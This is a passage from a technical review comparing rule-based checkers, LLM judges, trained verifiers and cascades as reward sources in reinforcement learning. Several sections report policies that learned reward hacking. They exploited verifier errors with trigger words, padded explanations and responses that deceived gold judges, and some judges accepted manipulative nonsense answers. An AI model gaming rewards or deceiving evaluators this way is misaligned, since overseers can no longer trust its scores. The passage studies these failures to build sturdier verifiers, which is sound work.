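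For SVV, the effect would depend on which errors remain. A policy could exploit SVV's acceptance of A5 only by getting the figure right, so this error would probably limit progress more than reverse it. An error that rewarded confident explanations with the wrong cause would be more dangerous. The 273 pairs don't show which errors a policy would exploit.

These experiments used simple arithmetic and artificial triggers, although a 32-billion-parameter OLMo model showed the same pattern. Errors in real verifiers aren't always so easy to exploit. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) reports training with unit tests that accepted some faulty programs but still had a positive J. The share of false positives didn't grow in any of three model families. But nearly half of the reward from these leaks went to programs with real bugs, mostly on a predictable set of tasks, so the problem was concentrated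 in a way the average didn't show.

### Correcting for known error rates

If a researcher knows a verifier's error rates, the first formula in this section can be solved for the true reward. Cai and colleagues call this backward correction:

$$\hat r = \frac{r - \text{FPR}}{J}$$

With the bare prompt's rates on the 273 pairs, an accepted answer would get a corrected reward of 1.13 and a rejected one −0.63. Correct answers would average 1 and wrong ones 0, as they should. A small J makes the correction noisy. With the rule-based checker's rates, the rewards would be 2.51 and −0.21, so a wrong verdict would shift the reward by more than 2.7.

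Using the corrected rewards in ordinary GRPO changes nothing, because the correction subtracts one constant and divides by another, and GRPO's normalization cancels both. If GRPO doesn't divide by the standard deviation, the correction has the same effect as a higher learning rate. Cai and colleagues therefore apply the corrected values directly in the policy update.

Their other method, forward correction, needs only the false-negative rate. It gives an accepted response a weight of FNR and a rejected one a weight of FNR − 1. For a correct answer, the average weight is

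$$(1-\text{FNR})\,\text{FNR} + \text{FNR}\,(\text{FNR}-1) = 0$$

For a wrong answer, the average is −J. Training then has no effect on correct answers on average and makes wrong ones less likely, so the policy moves in the right direction without any need to divide by J. To estimate the false-negative rate during training, Cai and colleagues send a random sample of a rule-based checker's rejections to a small language model. This method assumes that every answer the rules accept is correct, which would be a poor assumption for an LLM judge.

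One test of backward and forward correction used a verifier whose false negative rate depended on the answer's format. The verifier accepted 20% of wrong answers and rejected 5% of correct ones in some formats and 45% in others, so J, the true positive rate minus the false positive rate, was 0.75 or 0.35. Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B averaged 20.3% on six mathematics tests before training and 17.6% after training without correction. It reached 31.2% with backward correction and 31.9% with forward correction. Both methods also replace GRPO's normalized advantages, which may account for part of the gain.

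The uncorrected result also shows that a positive J doesn't guarantee improvement, since the model got worse even though J was positive for every format. The errors weren't independent across attempts, because the same response to the same question always received the same verdict.

Backward correction is sensitive to bad estimates of the error rates, especially overestimates, which make the denominator too small. Forward correction was more stable when Cai and colleagues gave it the wrong rate. El Mansouri and colleagues estimated the error rates of existing reward models from labelled data and applied a similar correction, which raised accuracy by up to 6.7 points in mathematics and 1.5 in programming.

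Even the true error rates aren't enough to correct the training signal if errors depend on the answer. In an experiment by Zhu and Kang, cited by Gupta and Joshi, the reference answers were wrong in ways that matched the model's mistakes. Forward correction failed there even with the true error rates. Gupta and Joshi also found no test of either correction against false positives that a policy can exploit.

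Both corrections can be expected to fail in that case because they use only the verdict and the average error rates. If a verifier accepts both a correct sum and an invented one containing "python", the two get the same corrected value, whatever the rates are. Telling them apart requires more information about the answers.

Egashira and colleagues tried supplying that information by using the perfect verifier at regular intervals. Using it on one step in ten overcame most of the damage from "Certainly" and from near misses. Preventing the "python" collapse required using it on every second step. In most cases the models kept producing the trigger but learned to combine it with correct arithmetic.

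## What happens when models are trained against each verifier

Only one experiment seems to have compared SVV with a plain LLM judge as a training reward, and SVV did slightly better. In an ablation study, Wang and colleagues trained the vision-language model Qwen2.5-VL-7B using GRPO with groups of eight and no KL penalty. In one run the reward was SVV's score for the final answer, and in another it came from a plain LLM judge. The starting model and the training data were the same.

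| Benchmark | Before training | Plain judge | SVV | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| V* | 68.3 | 78.4 | 79.7 | +1.3 |
| HRBench | 66.5 | 69.7 | 70.1 | +0.4 |
| InfoVQA | 78.1 | 80.9 | 82.3 | +1.4 |
| MMLongBench-Doc | 17.1 | 27.3 | 30.3 | +3.0 |
| SlideVQA | 39.3 | 54.5 | 54.1 | −0.4 |
| DUDE | 37.7 | 38.9 | 42.5 | +3.6 |
| EMMA | 20.1 | 29.1 | 30.9 | +1.8 |
| MMMU | 49.9 | 52.3 | 55.3 | +3.0 |
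| MathVista | 65.7 | 72.1 | 74.4 | +2.3 |
| Average | 49.2 | 55.9 | 57.7 | +1.8 |

The first three benchmarks test fine visual detail, the next three test long or complex documents, and the last three test reasoning. Training with the plain judge raised the average by 6.7 points, most of the 8.5-point gain from SVV. The full method, which adds a reward for describing the image accurately, averaged 60.5, so its additions contributed more than the switch from a plain judge to SVV.

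The "before training" scores are low partly because the model had to write its reasoning in an unfamiliar format. With its usual prompt, the untrained model averaged 51.9. The model trained with SVV beat those usual-prompt scores on all nine benchmarks, while the model trained with the plain judge scored below them on DUDE and MMMU.

Wang and colleagues report one run of each kind. All nine benchmark scores come from the same two trained models, so a single lucky run could have produced the lead on eight of them. They did no run with a rule-based reward, so the experiment provides no evidence that SVV trains a better model than rules do.

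The two rewards may also have differed in how they treated formatting, as well as in accuracy. SVV deducts points for a missing box, but checking equivalence doesn't require one. If the benchmarks' own graders look for boxed answers, better formatting could account for part of SVV's lead.

### Noise or reward hacking

Wang and colleagues attribute the gap to the high variance of the plain judge's rewards. They also report that the model learned to exploit the judge. That is a different problem from variance, because random errors largely cancel out and the model can only exploit an error it can trigger repeatedly.

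Verifier errors could explain a gap of this size even if the policy never exploited them. On the 273 test pairs, J was about 0.57 for the plain judge and 0.83 for SVV. If the same rates held in training, the plain judge would have provided about 69% as much signal as SVV. The policy actually made 79% as much progress with the plain judge as with SVV. This is only a rough check, since the pairs were unusually hard and progress needn't be proportional to J.

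Three further experiments could separate the two explanations:

- Score the policy's responses with a more reliable judge throughout training. With random errors, both rewards should rise together. With hacking, the training reward rises while the reliable one stalls or falls.
- Average several calls to the plain judge for each response. If the gap to SVV closed, variance between calls would be the likely cause.
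- Flip some of SVV's verdicts at random until its error rates match the plain judge's. If the policy still did better with SVV, the plain judge's errors must be harmful in some way that their rate doesn't capture.

### Rewards that part from an oracle's

Huang and colleagues applied the first kind of check to mathematics. They trained Qwen2.5-7B on DeepScaleR with GRPO. At each checkpoint, they had GPT-4o judge the policy's responses to 1,000 training questions, using it as the oracle, the verifier whose verdicts they treated as correct.

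In one run, the training reward came from the Hugging Face rule-based checker alone. In others, a language model reviewed the answers the checker rejected and could accept them. One of these models was a reasoning model with 1.5 billion parameters. Another was a copy of it that Huang and colleagues had fine-tuned on about 20,000 of its own judgments that agreed with GPT-4o's.

The fine-tuned verifier's reward jumped after about 450 steps, and the oracle's reward later fell steeply. The policy had found responses that the verifier accepted even though they didn't answer the question. The rule-based reward and the reward from the small model without fine-tuning both stayed close to the oracle's throughout.

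The same thing happened on two other training sets. The mathematics scores below are averages over six tests. GPQA-Diamond is a set of difficult science questions.

| Training set | Test | Before training | Rules alone | Rules and fine-tuned verifier | Rewards part near step |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepScaleR | Mathematics | 41.0 | 55.0 | 55.6 | 450 |
| Skywork-OR1 | Mathematics | 41.0 | 58.7 | 55.5 | 400 |
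| WebInstruct-Verified | GPQA-Diamond | 36.4 | 41.4 | 35.9 | 200 |

For mathematics, the table gives each run's best checkpoint, so it does not show the later collapse on DeepScaleR. A researcher who saw only the 55.6 might conclude that the fine-tuned verifier was slightly better than rules.

Tests on a fixed set of responses did not reveal which verifier the policy would exploit during training. Combined with the rules, the fine-tuned verifier had a precision of 98.3% and a recall of 97.3% on DeepScaleR, compared with 98.6% and 96.8% for the original small model, but the policy exploited only the fine-tuned verifier.

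Fine-tuning may not be the only reason, because the fine-tuned verifier also had a different prompt. That prompt was longer and included the question and four steps to follow, but no instruction to reject nonsensical answers. The shorter prompt for models without fine-tuning did include that instruction, at least in the static tests.

xVerify-3B-Ia, a verifier trained to output only a verdict, was more robust. When it reviewed the checker's rejections, its reward stayed within 0.004 of the oracle's in all the published measurements up to step 550. The policy then scored 21.7% on AIME24, a set of competition problems, compared with 15.3% for the best checkpoint trained with rules alone. Huang and colleagues suggest that a verifier's written reasoning gives a misleading response more opportunity to influence the verdict. But xVerify was also trained differently and was twice as large as the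 verifier that failed, so the lack of written reasoning may not explain its robustness.

### The cost of rejecting correct answers

The rule-based checker's errors were much less harmful, even when they were common. In the static test, it rejected 53% of correct answers on the general-science set, yet the policy trained on its verdicts gained five points on GPQA-Diamond.

Wrongly rejecting correct answers still hurts training. Gupta and Joshi report a comparison from *TinyV* by Xu and colleagues, in which a policy scored 51.82 when trained on a rule-based checker's verdicts and 54.46 when the researchers corrected the false negatives. With the errors left in, the policy learned more slowly early on and never caught up. The corrections probably came from TinyV, the small verifier model the paper is named after. Its false-positive rate is unreported, so perfect verdicts might have gained more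 than 2.6 points. Huang and colleagues found losses of a similar size. Their best runs with a model reviewing the rejections beat rules alone by 2.3 points on DeepScaleR and 3.6 in science.

One reason that rejecting correct answers doesn't hurt training more is that a policy can learn to write answers in a form the checker accepts. Gupta and Joshi cite a study in which policies learned to add a box to satisfy Math-Verify. In the same study, xVerify beat Math-Verify as a training reward by only 0.8 points. The difference in their accuracy on VerifyBench is far larger. Yan and colleagues measured 67.0% for Math-Verify and 92.0% for the largest xVerify model they tested. Static tests count every correct answer the checker can't read as an error, but a trained policy may have stopped writing many of those answers.

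Rules can still be exploited. With the logic checker that accepted lists of labels in place of a general rule, the training reward and the true reward began to diverge at about step 250. Gupta and Joshi report that the gap had reached 3.5 points on a 10-point scale by step 500. Huang and colleagues' checker left the policy little to exploit because it compared short answers with a reference.

### How accurate a judge needs to be

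Yan and colleagues also trained policies with judges of different accuracy. According to Gupta and Joshi's survey, policies got worse when the judge was at most 81% accurate and improved when it was at least 92% accurate. The survey gives no results for judges in between, so the accuracy at which training starts to help could be anywhere between those two figures.

The harm at 81% is surprising. If the figure comes from VerifyBench, it corresponds to a J of 0.62. If its errors were purely random, such a judge should still improve the policy, only more slowly. So the judges' errors were probably systematic, or some other feature of the training made it unstable.

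The bare prompt's 79.1% and SVV's 91.9% on the 273 pairs are not directly comparable with these thresholds, because the pairs were deliberately difficult and the same judges would probably score higher on ordinary responses. Training against Wang and colleagues' plain judge also raised the policy's average by 6.7 points, although the threshold implied harm.

The verifier's size can also matter. In an experiment by Plesner and colleagues that Gupta and Joshi summarise, a policy trained on Python problems levelled off at a best reward of 0.704 with a 4-billion-parameter verifier, but reached 0.871 with a 30-billion-parameter one.

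A more accurate judge can't make up for a rubric that omits important qualities. Gupta and Joshi describe a study of medical rubrics in which, with a weak judge, the share of newly credited criteria that the response didn't meet grew from 39% to 65% during training. A strong judge showed no such trend. Even so, judges without access to the rubric preferred the original model's answers on 78.4% of prompts, apparently because the trained model had learned to satisfy the rubric at the expense of qualities it left out.

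### Judges that reason before scoring

SVV's judge writes before it gives a score, as reasoning models do. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) tests how much such reasoning helps in training when there is no reference answer. A "gold-standard" judge, gpt-oss-120b, scored responses from 0 to 9, and smaller Qwen3 models learned to predict its scores. Some predicted the score immediately, while others learned to reproduce the gold-standard judge's reasoning first.

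After fine-tuning, reasoning and non-reasoning judges differed only slightly on fixed responses, but the difference was large when they were used to train policies. Policies trained with non-reasoning judges received steadily higher rewards from those judges while their scores from the gold judge fell. Policies trained with reasoning judges scored highly with both those judges and the gold judge. Training with a 4-billion-parameter reasoning judge produced a policy that the gold judge rated highly, while training with a 14-billion-parameter non-reasoning judge did not.

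The successful policies got their high scores by writing responses that deceived the gold judge. The same responses also deceived GPT-4.1, a different model. One policy based on Llama-3.1-8B won about 90% of creative-writing comparisons against Gemini 2.0 Flash and ranked above several much stronger models. The reasoning judges passed on the gold judge's preferences so well that the policy could exploit the gold judge's weaknesses without being trained on its scores.

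Some follow-up experiments by Liu, Yu and colleagues bear on protocol design. They gave non-reasoning judges rubrics written by the gold judge, but the policies trained against those judges still did poorly. When reasoning judges reasoned at greater length, the gold judge scored the resulting policies higher. Reasoning judges trained only on the gold judge's scores, without its reasoning, were less effective. The advantage of reasoning judges thus depended both on writing out their reasoning and on what they had learned to write.

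A reference answer might have limited the deception, since the judge could have checked the response against it. But these results show why an LLM oracle isn't fully reliable. If a policy can deceive the oracle too, the two rewards will rise together and comparing them won't reveal the hacking.

### Different defects, different damage

*Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues, 2026) avoids that problem by using a task in which a program can calculate the true reward. The model being trained explains why a set of access rules allows or blocks a request. Each request has ten features, such as the user's role and the tool requested. The features have 124,416 possible combinations, few enough for the program to find every smallest set of features that guarantees the decision.

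Let $E$ be the features that the explanation cites, and $U$ all the features that belong to at least one of these smallest sets $m$. Then

$$P = \frac{|E \cap U|}{|E|}, \qquad R = \max_m \frac{|E \cap m|}{|m|}$$

The reward is the harmonic mean of precision $P$ and recall $R$, minus small penalties for excessive length or the wrong decision. Suppose only one set of three features guarantees the decision. An explanation that cites exactly those three features scores 1. One that also cites five irrelevant features has a precision of 3/8 and a recall of 1, so it scores 0.55.

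Arunkumar and colleagues trained a 4-billion-parameter model for 150 steps against this exact verifier and several defective versions of it. The true reward was 0.731 before training. Where the table has two figures, they come from two runs.

| Verifier | Its own reward at the end | True reward at the end |
|---|---|---|
| Exact | 0.93, 0.89 | 0.838, 0.905 |
| LLM identifies the cited features | 1.00 | 0.865 |
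| Uses rules with one rule missing | 0.62, 0.46 | 0.875, 0.840 |
| Misreads each feature 5% of the time | 0.81 | 0.821 |
| Misreads each feature 15% of the time | 0.52, 0.35 | 0.678, 0.648 |
| Checks only the decision | 1.00 | 0.714 |
| Ignores irrelevant features (recall only) | 1.00 | 0.692 |
| Checks only that the cited features suffice | 1.00, 0.99 | 0.667, 0.639 |

The reward a verifier gives barely indicates how much harm training against it does. Four verifiers gave rewards of about 1.00, but the true reward ranged from 0.639 to 0.865. The verifier with a missing rule gave low rewards but did little harm, because it still ranked most explanations in the right order, and GRPO depends mainly on the ranking.

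When trained against either of the last two verifiers in the table, the policy learned to pad its explanations. Neither verifier penalized irrelevant features, so the policy cited more of them, up to 8.6 of the ten on average in one run. With the verifier that checked only the decision, nearly every response gave the right decision, so in 137 of the 150 steps the rewards within each group were identical and the policy learned nothing.

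The LLM judge did no measurable harm, but it only identified which features an explanation cited, and a program calculated the score. This is closer to SVV's copying step than to a free verdict on the whole response. The result also comes from a single run.

To predict the damage, Arunkumar and colleagues measured each verifier's selection error, the probability that it scores the worse of two explanations higher. They multiplied this by the share of training steps on which rewards differed within a group. When this product was the same, verifiers that scored too generously did about 2.3 times as much damage as those that scored too strictly. A generous verifier can reward a bad habit that the policy can learn, while a strict one mostly fails to reward good responses.

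In ten further runs with different software and models, checking only sufficiency always lowered the true reward, but by 0.017 to 0.096 instead of the original 0.218. The ratio between generous and strict verifiers was 3.2 in the replication, with an interval from 1.0 to 10.5, so generous errors could be anywhere from no worse than strict ones to about ten times as bad.

By this measure, the three verifiers in Wang and colleagues' static test carry different risks. The rule-based checker was too strict and the bare prompt was too lenient. SVV also leaned towards accepting answers, but made far fewer errors.

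### Whether written steps would stop exploitation

Some LLM judges accept empty or formulaic responses, and policies trained against these judges have learned to produce them, though not in every run. In one experiment that Gupta and Joshi cite, training on MATH with the same judge collapsed for five of ten random seeds. A single successful run, like the one with SVV, is therefore weak evidence that a judge can't be exploited.

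SVV's procedure might block the simplest cases because it includes a step that the bare prompt lacks. If a response to a numerical question contains no answer, the judge should write "None" for the boxed content, find no match and give a score of 0.

That protection depends on the judge carrying out the step correctly. The verifier that Huang and colleagues' policy exploited also had instructions to review the question, compare the answers, explain the comparison and then decide. In one published example, the verifier attributed the reference value to a response that didn't contain it, then judged the two equivalent. An SVV judge could make the same mistake when it copies out the model's answer. The failure may be less likely with SVV, because its steps are more specific and its judge is about nine times as large.

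Explicit warnings in a judge's prompt don't guarantee that it will resist manipulation either. Liu, Yu and colleagues added a rule and formatting safeguards to their judging prompt to counter attempts by earlier policies to manipulate the score. The gold judge also reasoned at length before scoring, but the policies' answers still misled it.

SVV is probably weakest on sentence answers. For these, the judge has to write down the answer that the response implies, so it may read a missing answer into a vague response. It can also give partial credit, so a response that only partly fools the judge can still score higher than others in its group.

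The SVV paper's static test doesn't measure any of this. Its wrong answers were the kinds of mistake a model makes when it tries to answer the question, and none was an attempt to manipulate the judge. SVV's false-positive rate of about 13% on these pairs could therefore be much higher or lower than its rate on responses from a policy that has learned to exploit it.

The benchmark scores rule out a complete collapse in the SVV run, but Wang and colleagues didn't publish an oracle's reward during training to compare with SVV's. They trained for about 16 hours on 16 GPUs, while Huang and colleagues trained for about three days on 32 GPUs of the same type. On DeepScaleR, Huang and colleagues' policy took 450 steps to find the verifier's weakness. A longer run against SVV, repeated with several seeds and scored by people at intervals, would be a much better test.

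## Combining rules with a judge, and what it costs

A rule that compares short answers with a reference rarely accepts a wrong one, so most of its mistakes are correct answers that it rejects. A cascade therefore returns 1 if the rule accepts the response, and calls a language model only if the rule rejects it. Huang and colleagues call this a hybrid verifier, and Xu and colleagues trained a small model, TinyV, to check the rule's rejections. One of the mathematics checkers in NVIDIA's toolkit also has an optional LLM judge as a fallback.

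With the invented responses, the rule accepts A1 and A5, so they never reach the judge, and A5 passes despite its wrong year. The other five go to the judge, which would probably accept A2, A3 and B1 and reject A4. It could accept or reject B2. The cascade would then accept all four correct answers, plus A5 and perhaps B2. This assumes that the judge receives the whole response. Huang and colleagues gave their judge only the extracted answer. If the extraction program looks for a box, it would find no answer in A3 or B1.

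### The error rates of a cascade

Let $f_R$ and $n_R$ be the rule's false-positive and false-negative rates, and $f_M$ and $n_M$ the model's. A cascade rejects a correct answer only if both parts reject it, and accepts a wrong one if either part accepts it. If their errors are independent,

$$\text{FNR} = n_R\,n_M, \qquad \text{FPR} = f_R + (1-f_R)\,f_M$$

The false-negative rate is therefore lower than either part's. The rule's false positives all remain, and the model adds its own. The table applies the formulas to error rates from earlier sections.

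| Rule and judge | Correct answers rejected | Wrong answers accepted | J, rule alone | J, judge alone | J, cascade |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rule and LLM verifier on MATH-500 | 1.7% | 33.6% | 0.90 | 0.50 | 0.65 |
| Rules and bare prompt on the 273 pairs | 4.2% | 40.6% | 0.37 | 0.57 | 0.55 |
| Rules and SVV on the 273 pairs | 1.9% | About 20% | 0.37 | 0.83 | 0.78 |

In every row, either the rule or the judge alone would do better than the cascade. On MATH-500 the rule made no false positives, so the cascade can beat it only if $n_R(1-n_M) > f_M$. The rule rejected 10.4% of correct answers, so the LLM verifier, at its recall, would have had to accept fewer than 8.7% of wrong answers, but it accepted 33.6%.

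On the 273 pairs, the rule is the weak part because it accepted about ten wrong answers, which SVV would never check. A stricter rule that accepted only exact matches would settle 61 of the pairs without a judge call and add no false positives.

### Answers that are hard for both parts

The independence assumption is too optimistic. Huang and colleagues measured several models twice, once on all responses and once on only those the Hugging Face checker had not accepted. The next table uses their results for Skywork-OR1, the hardest of their four mathematics sets. For every 1,000 correct responses, the checker alone accepts 877, along with about 11 wrong ones. The last three columns, calculated from the published precision and recall, show what each model adds.

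| Model that reviews the rejections | Recall, all responses | Recall, rule's rejections | Correct answers added if independent | Correct answers added | Wrong answers added |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 72.1% | 33% | 89 | 26 | 33 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 88.0% | 34% | 108 | 27 | 16 |
| xVerify-3B-Ia | 92.5% | 71% | 114 | 81 | About 0 |
| general-verifier | 95.8% | 84% | 118 | 99 | 9 |

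The first two are general-purpose models, and the last two were trained to check answers. All four recognise a much smaller share of the correct answers among the rule's rejections than in the whole set, because the ones that a rule misses often require a conversion or calculation that a small model also gets wrong. The smallest general-purpose model accepts more wrong answers than correct ones from these rejections. The judge's overall accuracy is therefore a poor guide to how a cascade will perform, and testing the judge on the rule's rejections gives a better prediction.

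The rule also corrects some of the judge's errors. Huang and colleagues found that small models sometimes overthink easy cases. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B accepted 72.1% of the correct answers by itself, but the cascade accepted 90.3%.

### Letting the model extract and the rule compare

The model can also run first. It reads the response and writes the final answer in a standard form, then a program compares that answer with the reference. Arunkumar and colleagues' LLM-based verifier for access rules worked much like this. For A3, the model might write "9500000", which a program with a rule for "million" could match to "9.5 million".

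In this order, false negatives accumulate instead of cancelling out. If the model extracts the answer correctly with probability $x$, and the rule recognises a share $1-n$ of the correctly extracted answers, the verifier accepts only $x(1-n)$ of the correct responses. With 95% for both, that is about 90%. (This ignores the occasional bad extraction that happens to match the reference.)

The advantage is that the model doesn't need to see the reference, so it can't copy the reference value into its account of the response the way the verifier in Huang and colleagues' experiment did. But the method fails on B1, because no standard form would make the paraphrase identical to the reference sentence.

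SVV puts extraction, sorting and comparison into one prompt, so a model does even the work that a program could do without error, such as comparing two option letters. A researcher could instead store the type with each question, let a program handle letters and exact matches, and send only the remaining answers to the judge. Wang and colleagues didn't test such a split. The closest evidence comes from Zhao and colleagues, who improved their results by having code settle the clearer cases first.

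### What cascades gained in training

Xu and colleagues fine-tuned TinyV from a 1.5-billion-parameter model on 159,000 labelled examples. It receives the question, the reference and the policy's answer, and outputs only "True" or "False". They then trained two policies on 5,000 mathematics questions, one with the Prime Verifier rules alone and the other with the rules followed by TinyV. The table shows the difference TinyV made, in points.

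| Test | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen2.5-Math-7B |
|---|---|---|
| HardVerify-Math | +10.0 | +6.4 |
| MATH | +1.0 | +1.0 |
| AMC | −1.2 | +4.8 |
| Olympiad | +0.8 | −1.0 |
| Average | +2.6 | +2.8 |

TinyV added only 6% to the training cost, but most of the gain comes from HardVerify-Math, a set of 250 questions that Xu and colleagues assembled because rules tend to misjudge the answers. Without that set, the average gains are 0.2 and 1.6 points. The training questions were also ones on which the rules had rejected correct answers, so TinyV had more errors to correct than it would on an ordinary set.

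The other three tests may understate the benefit, because Xu and colleagues graded them with Prime Verifier itself. Training with TinyV does less to push a policy toward writing answers in a form that Prime Verifier can parse, and the policy loses points on these tests when its answers aren't in that form.

Huang and colleagues' best cascade on DeepScaleR raised the average score on six mathematics tests from 55.0 to 57.3 and increased training time by 25.7%. The cascade used DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, which did very badly on Skywork-OR1. On DeepScaleR, the model added about 33 correct and 9 wrong answers per 1,000 correct responses.

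A gain of 2.3 points seems large for such a small change. Training with rules alone raised the average by 14 points, so if progress were proportional to recall, 3.5% more signal would add only about half a point. Both figures come from the best checkpoint of a single run, so luck may explain some of the difference. Another likely reason is that a recovered answer helps more than average when the rule has rejected everything else in its group. Early in Xu and colleagues' training, the rules found no correct response to about 50% of the prompts, compared with 35% under LLM labels.

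The two cascades had similar average gains, but on different tests, so we can't tell from them which model was the better reviewer. TinyV uses less compute because it writes only one word, while Huang and colleagues' model reasons before it answers. Xu and colleagues also trained a version of TinyV that wrote an analysis first, but found it too slow to be practical for reinforcement learning.

Cai and colleagues' forward correction uses less compute, since it sends only about 10% of the rule's rejections to a small verifier. Gupta and Joshi report that, with real verifiers, Cai and colleagues' corrections gained 1.2 to 2.8 points over the rule alone.

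### Verifiers trained to check answers

A general-purpose model needs a prompt that explains the task, but a model fine-tuned on labelled verdicts can learn the task from examples. In *xVerify*, Chen, Yu and colleagues (2025) trained 14 such models, with 0.5 to 32 billion parameters. They collected responses from 19 models to questions from 24 datasets. GPT-4o labelled each response twice, and people checked the disagreements and the harder mathematics problems. To add variety, Chen and colleagues rewrote answers in equivalent forms and changed the sentences that introduced them. The final training set had 43,204 examples.

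On the main test set, the 3-billion-parameter xVerify-3B-Ib was 97.3% accurate and Math-Verify only 65.9%. The lead depends heavily on the type of question.

| Type of question | Math-Verify | xVerify-3B-Ib |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 86.7% | 96.2% |
| Multiple choice | 53.8% | 97.4% |
| Short answer | 71.9% | 97.2% |
| Classification | 29.7% | 99.7% |

These differences help explain why xVerify's lead as a training reward was only 0.8 points. Much of the 31-point lead comes from questions that Math-Verify was not designed to check. The lead is 9.5 points on mathematics and 6.5 on datasets that were new to xVerify. If the policy was trained on mathematics, as is usual with Math-Verify, only the lead on mathematics would matter.

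Half of the prompt templates that Chen and colleagues used to collect responses did not specify an answer format, so the static test includes many formatting problems that a policy would learn to avoid in training.

Liu and colleagues trained CompassVerifier, a family of models with 3 to 32 billion parameters, on harder cases. They added equivalent versions of complex formulas, examples based on more than 20 kinds of judging error, and many rewordings of the prompt. The 7-billion-parameter version was 87.5% accurate on VerifierBench, compared with 80.8% for an 8-billion-parameter xVerify and 81.1% for GPT-4.1. Its training data came from the same collection process as the benchmark, which probably raised its score there. On VerifyBench-Hard, which another group built, its lead over the same xVerify model was smaller (88.1% to 83.2%).

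The rewordings helped when Liu and colleagues switched to VerifyBench's own prompt. CompassVerifier's accuracy stayed above 86%, while xVerify stopped following the instructions altogether. A researcher therefore can't assume that a trained verifier would follow a new protocol such as SVV. Liu and colleagues also report that CompassVerifier, used as a reward, produced better policies than Math-Verify, general-purpose judges and other trained verifiers.

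*BERT-as-a-Judge* (2026) uses an encoder, a type of model that reads a text and scores each possible verdict without writing anything. Such a model can't follow written steps, but it also writes no reasoning that a misleading response could influence.

In a cascade, the rule doesn't protect the model from manipulative answers. If the policy answers with a single brace, the rule rejects it and passes it to the model. Huang and colleagues tested how often models accept such answers by pairing 471 questions with nonsense and other manipulative answers. For six representative kinds of attack, xVerify-3B-Ia accepted at most 1.1% of the answers. The general-verifier model, which writes out its reasoning, accepted between 3.6% and 28.5%, although policies trained against it showed no sign of exploiting this weakness.

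Qwen2.5-14B, the model behind SVV's judge, accepted 16.4% of the answers built from HTML or Markdown formatting and at most 2.3% of any other kind. The test used a different prompt from SVV's, so these figures don't measure how often SVV accepts such answers.

### What each part costs

The running cost of a judge depends mainly on how often the program calls it and how much it writes. The verdict on A3 takes an estimated 70 tokens in the SVV template. For a sentence answer, the judge also has to write two sentences and compare them, which might take 100 to 200 tokens.

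| Method | Work for a new kind of answer | Judge calls per response | Tokens written per verdict | Evidence left by a wrong verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rule-based checker | New rules and tests | 0 | 0 | The extracted answer and the rule that failed |
| Bare prompt | Often none | 1 | 1 or 2 | The verdict alone |
| SVV | New instructions for that type | 1 | About 70 to 200 (estimate) | The type, the copied answer and the comparison |
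| Trained verifier such as xVerify | Perhaps new labelled examples and training | 1 | A few | The verdict alone |
| Cascade | None if the judge can handle it | 1 for each rejection | Depends on the judge | Which part accepted the answer, if the program records it |

A cascade saves the most judge calls when the policy is usually right. If the rule accepts 90% of correct answers and no wrong ones, the judge reviews 32.5% of responses when three quarters are correct, but 77.5% when only a quarter are. The cascade therefore saves far fewer judge calls on hard questions.

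Huang and colleagues trained with 1,024 prompts per step and eight responses to each, so each step needed 8,192 verdicts. SVV would generate about 570,000 tokens for these verdicts if all the answers were short. If the policy's responses averaged 1,000 tokens, the judge would generate 7% as much text as the policy. A judge twice the policy's size would then add roughly 14% to the computation for generating text, plus the computation for reading each prompt and response. The delay could be longer than this suggests, because GRPO can't calculate a group's advantages until the group's last verdict arrives, or shorter, because verdicts can run in parallel.

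Written reasoning also costs more when the judge is a paid service. Having GPT-4o judge the 6,122 responses in their test set cost Chen and colleagues $13.09 without reasoning and $20.15 with it. At the same prices, 500 training steps of 8,192 verdicts each would cost about $8,800 without reasoning and $13,500 with it. Reasoning raised accuracy from 96.4% to 97.0% on the test set but lowered it from 96.2% to 95.9% on the newer datasets. That reasoning was free-form, so the comparison doesn't show what SVV's steps would add.

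Rules cost almost nothing to run, but a programmer has to write and maintain them for each kind of answer. NVIDIA's current documentation recommends a deterministic match whenever a program can decide correctness from the output and the information stored with the task, because it is usually faster, cheaper and more reproducible than an LLM judge. A program could check answers to the airport question this way if the prompt required a boxed figure and the program had a rule for "million". No practical set of rules could check answers to the bridge question.

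Huang and colleagues similarly recommend rules where both precision and recall are high, a cascade where the rules miss too many correct answers, and a model that outputs only a verdict if training needs a model at all. The last recommendation conflicts with SVV's design, which relies on written steps. No one seems to have compared SVV with a trained verifier on the same responses.

NVIDIA advises saving the extracted answer and each part's score with the final reward, whichever parts a researcher combines. In a cascade, the researcher can then check by hand only the answers that the rule rejected and the judge accepted. If many of these are correct and share a form, such as "9,500,000" for "9.5 million", the researcher can add a rule that accepts that form and avoid those judge calls in future.
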